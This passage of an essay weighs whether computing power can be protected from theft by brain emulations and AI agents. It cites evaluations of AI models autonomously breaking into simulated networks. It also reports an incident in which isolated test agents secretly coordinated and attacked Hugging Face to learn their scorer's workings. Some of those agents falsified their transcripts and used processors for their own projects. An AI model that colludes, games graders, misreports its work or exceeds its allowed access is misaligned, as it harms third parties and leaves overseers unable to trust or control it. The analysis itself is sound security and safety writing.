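But a human scan would be very expensive. Schons extrapolates from the mouse at today's equipment prices and estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each one after that. On the figures above, the computers for an emulation would cost at most $2 billion. Running a second copy of someone already scanned would therefore cost perhaps a tenth as much as scanning someone else, and the difference would grow as computers became cheaper. The owners would have a strong reason to copy the few people they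 had already scanned.

A few brains would then serve as templates for many emulations, as Sandberg feared, even though scanning had not come last. If the first working model is a composite of many brains, as Schons expects, there might be only one template.

The argument could still hold if scanning became cheaper. Schons uses a billion dollars per human map as a target, which would require costs to fall to about one cent per neuron, and Robert McIntyre's 2023 figure was below $100 million. At McIntyre's price, a project could scan several people for the cost of the computers to run one. Scanning early helps only if it also becomes cheap enough to scan many different people before emulation works.

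### Many copies of a trained model

De novo AI already has the overhang that emulation lacks. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough hardware to run many copies. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes an estimate that the chips used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing ten words a second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the number of copies for a future model to be in the millions.

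Companies now have the hardware to run many copies of a model, and are using it, before training is over. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the results, so most of the chips are used to run it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the first stage of training and about 10,500 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran the model for every one that updated it.

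In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Li and Bye made a worldwide estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026). The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of chips and how many agents those chips could run. They arrived at 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, or billions using efficient open models. Slow data center construction could delay this, and an agent is not equivalent to a human worker. Still, Li and Bye calculate that the agents could easily work more hours than all the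 knowledge workers in the United States.

The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The number of agents it can support is growing faster. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

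Engineers can also free hardware for more copies by replacing an AI model with a smaller one that does the same job. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Engineers would have less scope to shrink an emulation, because it has to reproduce how a particular brain works, including any inefficiencies.

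## Can computing power be protected from theft?

### From stolen computers to stolen labour

An emulation that seized a data center could staff it at once with copies of itself, all starting with the same aim, whereas someone who seizes a factory still has to find people to work in it. The thousandfold gain in capacity that Eckersley described to Open Philanthropy would be just as large if the emulation stole the extra resources.

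Suppose a computer able to run one emulation costs $1 million, and the emulation earns $200,000 a year beyond its running costs. If owners have enforceable property rights in CPU cycles, the emulation needs five years to pay for a second computer. A loan would speed this up, but lenders, sellers and courts would have some control over how fast the population grew. If the emulation can instead take over one such computer a week, and each copy can do the same, there are 1,024 emulations after ten weeks. Growth slows only when the vulnerable computers run out.

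Property rights can survive some theft, as they survive shoplifting. Criminals already take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the owners lose electricity and processor time but not control of the economy. The rights fail when owners can't find a thief and take their machines back before the thief has used them to capture more.

### When the attacker always wins

One of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". A reader called it "intriguing and disturbing" in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm. If attackers did always win, buying computers would be a poor investment, because the best hackers would end up using them. A country could lose much of its emulated workforce overnight without being invaded. It would also struggle to judge a rival's strength, since the rival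 could quickly enlarge its workforce by stealing computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg presumably had this kind of instability in mind when they called emulation potentially "destabilizing" for geopolitics.

Eckersley warned that groups of emulations might attack one another pre-emptively out of fear. A simple example shows how much this risk depends on security. Two groups own equal amounts of computing power, and only the first attack counts. An attacker has a 30% chance of taking all of the other group's computing power and a 70% chance of failing and losing half its own. On average, attacking leaves a group with 95% of what it had, so a group that feels safe won't attack. But once it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will attack, waiting becomes the worse choice, and the rival can reason in the same way. If better defences cut the chance of success to 5%,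 waiting would still be better even for a group that was certain its rival was about to attack.

Theft would also speed up the selection Eckersley feared, which favours aggressive or fast-copying emulations. If emulations have to buy their computers, a fast-copying type would take years to spread, and a government could tax or restrict it. A type that steals computers and doubles its numbers every week could grow from 1% of the population to a majority within seven weeks.

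An emulation is also a file on the machine that runs it. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg lists illegal copying, editing and instant erasure among the dangers emulations would face. A thief might therefore prefer to steal skilled emulations and force them to work. This would give the thief labour without the shared aim that Eckersley's argument assumes. The emulations would have even more reason to fear an attack.

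The Orion's Arm reader added that these problems might be worse if de novo AI came first, because a very capable AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. De novo AI has since arrived before brain emulation, and it can already hack computer systems.

### Why the advice on openness reverses

If developers publish the methods and source code for brain emulation, anyone with enough computers can run an emulation. When computers are secure, people can only use machines they own or rent, so power spreads among many owners. Outsiders can also check the published code for faults. In 2015, Eckersley was similarly concerned that AI development, which was mostly happening privately in large companies, could leave power with a small group. He thought more openness might reduce this risk but could have drawbacks of its own.

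When computers are insecure, the published code also helps thieves. Someone who could break into a data center but knew no neuroscience could use the code to fill it with emulations. Keeping the code secret would prevent this, at least for a while.

Keeping source code secret also depends on computer security. A developer who can't protect a data center probably can't protect the source code stored there. If attackers always won, the code would leak anyway, and the most skilled thieves would get it first. Secrecy would do the most good if a few laboratories could guard a file but most owners couldn't guard their machines. Eckersley and Sandberg were therefore right to say only that openness "may" be more dangerous when computers are very insecure.

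Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards openness because they saw some arguments that the computers could be secured. Eckersley gave a reason for similar optimism in 2015. He said engineers could already build computers that were encrypted at every level but didn't, because such machines are less convenient to work with. Cloud companies, for example, encrypt data on its way to their servers but process it unencrypted. On this view, people could fix much of the insecurity if they chose to. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Eckersley's organisation, EFF, published scorecards showing which email providers encrypted messages between their servers. This helped raise the share that did so from about a third to two-thirds in a year.

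Encryption mainly protects information. A thief who can't read an owner's files may still be able to run another program on the owner's processors.

### Breaking in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

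The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security controls, and the designers had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

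The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. No security team was watching the network, so, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access on a live network. The simulated network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

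Some targets are still too hard for AI models. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges at 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated the attack for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of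 mistakes in the test. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### Holding on to stolen computers

An emulation that lived by stealing computing power would have to break into machines, run its own program on them, and stay hidden or resist removal long enough to gain from the theft. The AISI test measured none of the steps after the break-in, and the Hugging Face attackers wanted information, not computing power.

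But the July incident does bear on property rights in CPU cycles, because OpenAI lost some control over what its own computers were doing. The company had given the agents processor time for a test, and they used it for projects of their own for several days. An emulation at work would similarly already be inside its employer's computers, so it could misuse them without breaking in.

The agents also looked for ways to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successfully falsified passages, all on a small scale. The agents studied how to edit or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. The agents' use of OpenAI's processors for their own projects is the closest of these cases to theft of computing power, although they seem to have cared about their scores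 rather than about making more copies of themselves.

The incident is also some evidence for Eckersley's claim that copies can work together easily. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which human employees rarely do for strangers. But they still needed managing. One agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of that work. Capacity might therefore grow more slowly than the number of copies, even when they all want the same thing.

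For now, an emulation's size would help protect computers from it. Each emulation would need at least 10,000 advanced chips, by the earlier estimate, and the chips must exchange signals constantly, so a thief couldn't run one on thousands of hacked home computers. The thief would have to keep control of a large part of a data center while it drew tens of megawatts, and the operator could cut the power. This gives Eckersley and Sandberg another argument for early emulation, because as hardware improves, an emulation might fit on a machine that nobody watches closely. Many language models already run on a few chips, so stolen computers can run copies of them.

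### Attackers and defenders

AI can help defenders because they have some natural advantages. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create new ones, flaws should become rarer. Programmers can also prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system, and AI could make such proofs practical for ordinary software. A proof wouldn't stop someone with a stolen password, though. It also wouldn't have stopped the agents in July from communicating, because they used a shared service whose designers never meant it to keep users apart.

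The number of software vulnerabilities being fixed is rising quickly. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the developers of the Linux kernel alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

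Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Horne's colleague Dave Chismon thinks AI will nevertheless help attackers more. He argues that an AI can easily tell whether an attack has worked and keep trying until one does, while good defence has no such clear result. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each important step. By contrast, an attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails.

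Both arguments are sound, but an attacker can use a newly found flaw immediately, while defenders benefit only after someone has written, tested and installed a fix. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of known flaws, and AI doubles the number found in a year from 50,000 to 100,000. At the same rate, attackers would exploit 1,000 flaws instead of 500.

In the speech that Martin reported, Horne said that attackers can now find and exploit, on a much larger scale, vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", and that these were a greater danger than new kinds of attack.

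Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency thought none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were finding familiar mistakes faster and more cheaply.

At the end of 2026, attackers have the advantage in breaking into computers. Most of that advantage comes from neglected repairs and ordinary mistakes, which owners could correct, so the evidence does not show that insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". But it also gives little reason to be confident that owners will correct them in time.

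### Open models today

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the weights, the trained numbers that determine the models' behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. They are the closest current equivalent to the open emulation technology that Eckersley and Sandberg discussed.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in general ability in early December. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Earlier in the year AISI had found a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

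If Epoch AI's figure holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. AISI's caution that its results don't reflect public use would then matter much less, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. OpenAI can limit its more permissive version to approved security workers and monitor how they use it, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control after release. The NCSC already names cheap, capable open models as one cause of the autumn's attacks, along with illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

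Eckersley and Sandberg's rule would favour openness for these models if owners could keep their computers secure. Computers are not secure enough today against models with the strongest hacking skills, so the rule gives a reason not to publish those models' weights now. It gives much less reason to hold back models that add little to what attackers can already do. Because the problem is largely that repairs are slow, the rule also supports delay more than permanent secrecy. Developers could give defenders a new model first and publish the weights once the flaws it can find have been fixed. The present gap of six to seven months acts as such a delay, but it protects only owners who install the repairs in time.

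Closed development still has the drawback that worried Eckersley, since a few companies would control the most capable systems. Defenders outside those companies would also have weaker tools than the people inside them.

The comparison with emulation is imperfect. Anyone who copies published model weights has a complete, working AI, but open emulation software would be useless without a brain scan to run on it. Developers could publish all their methods and code while each person kept control of their own scan, as long as the computer holding it was secure.
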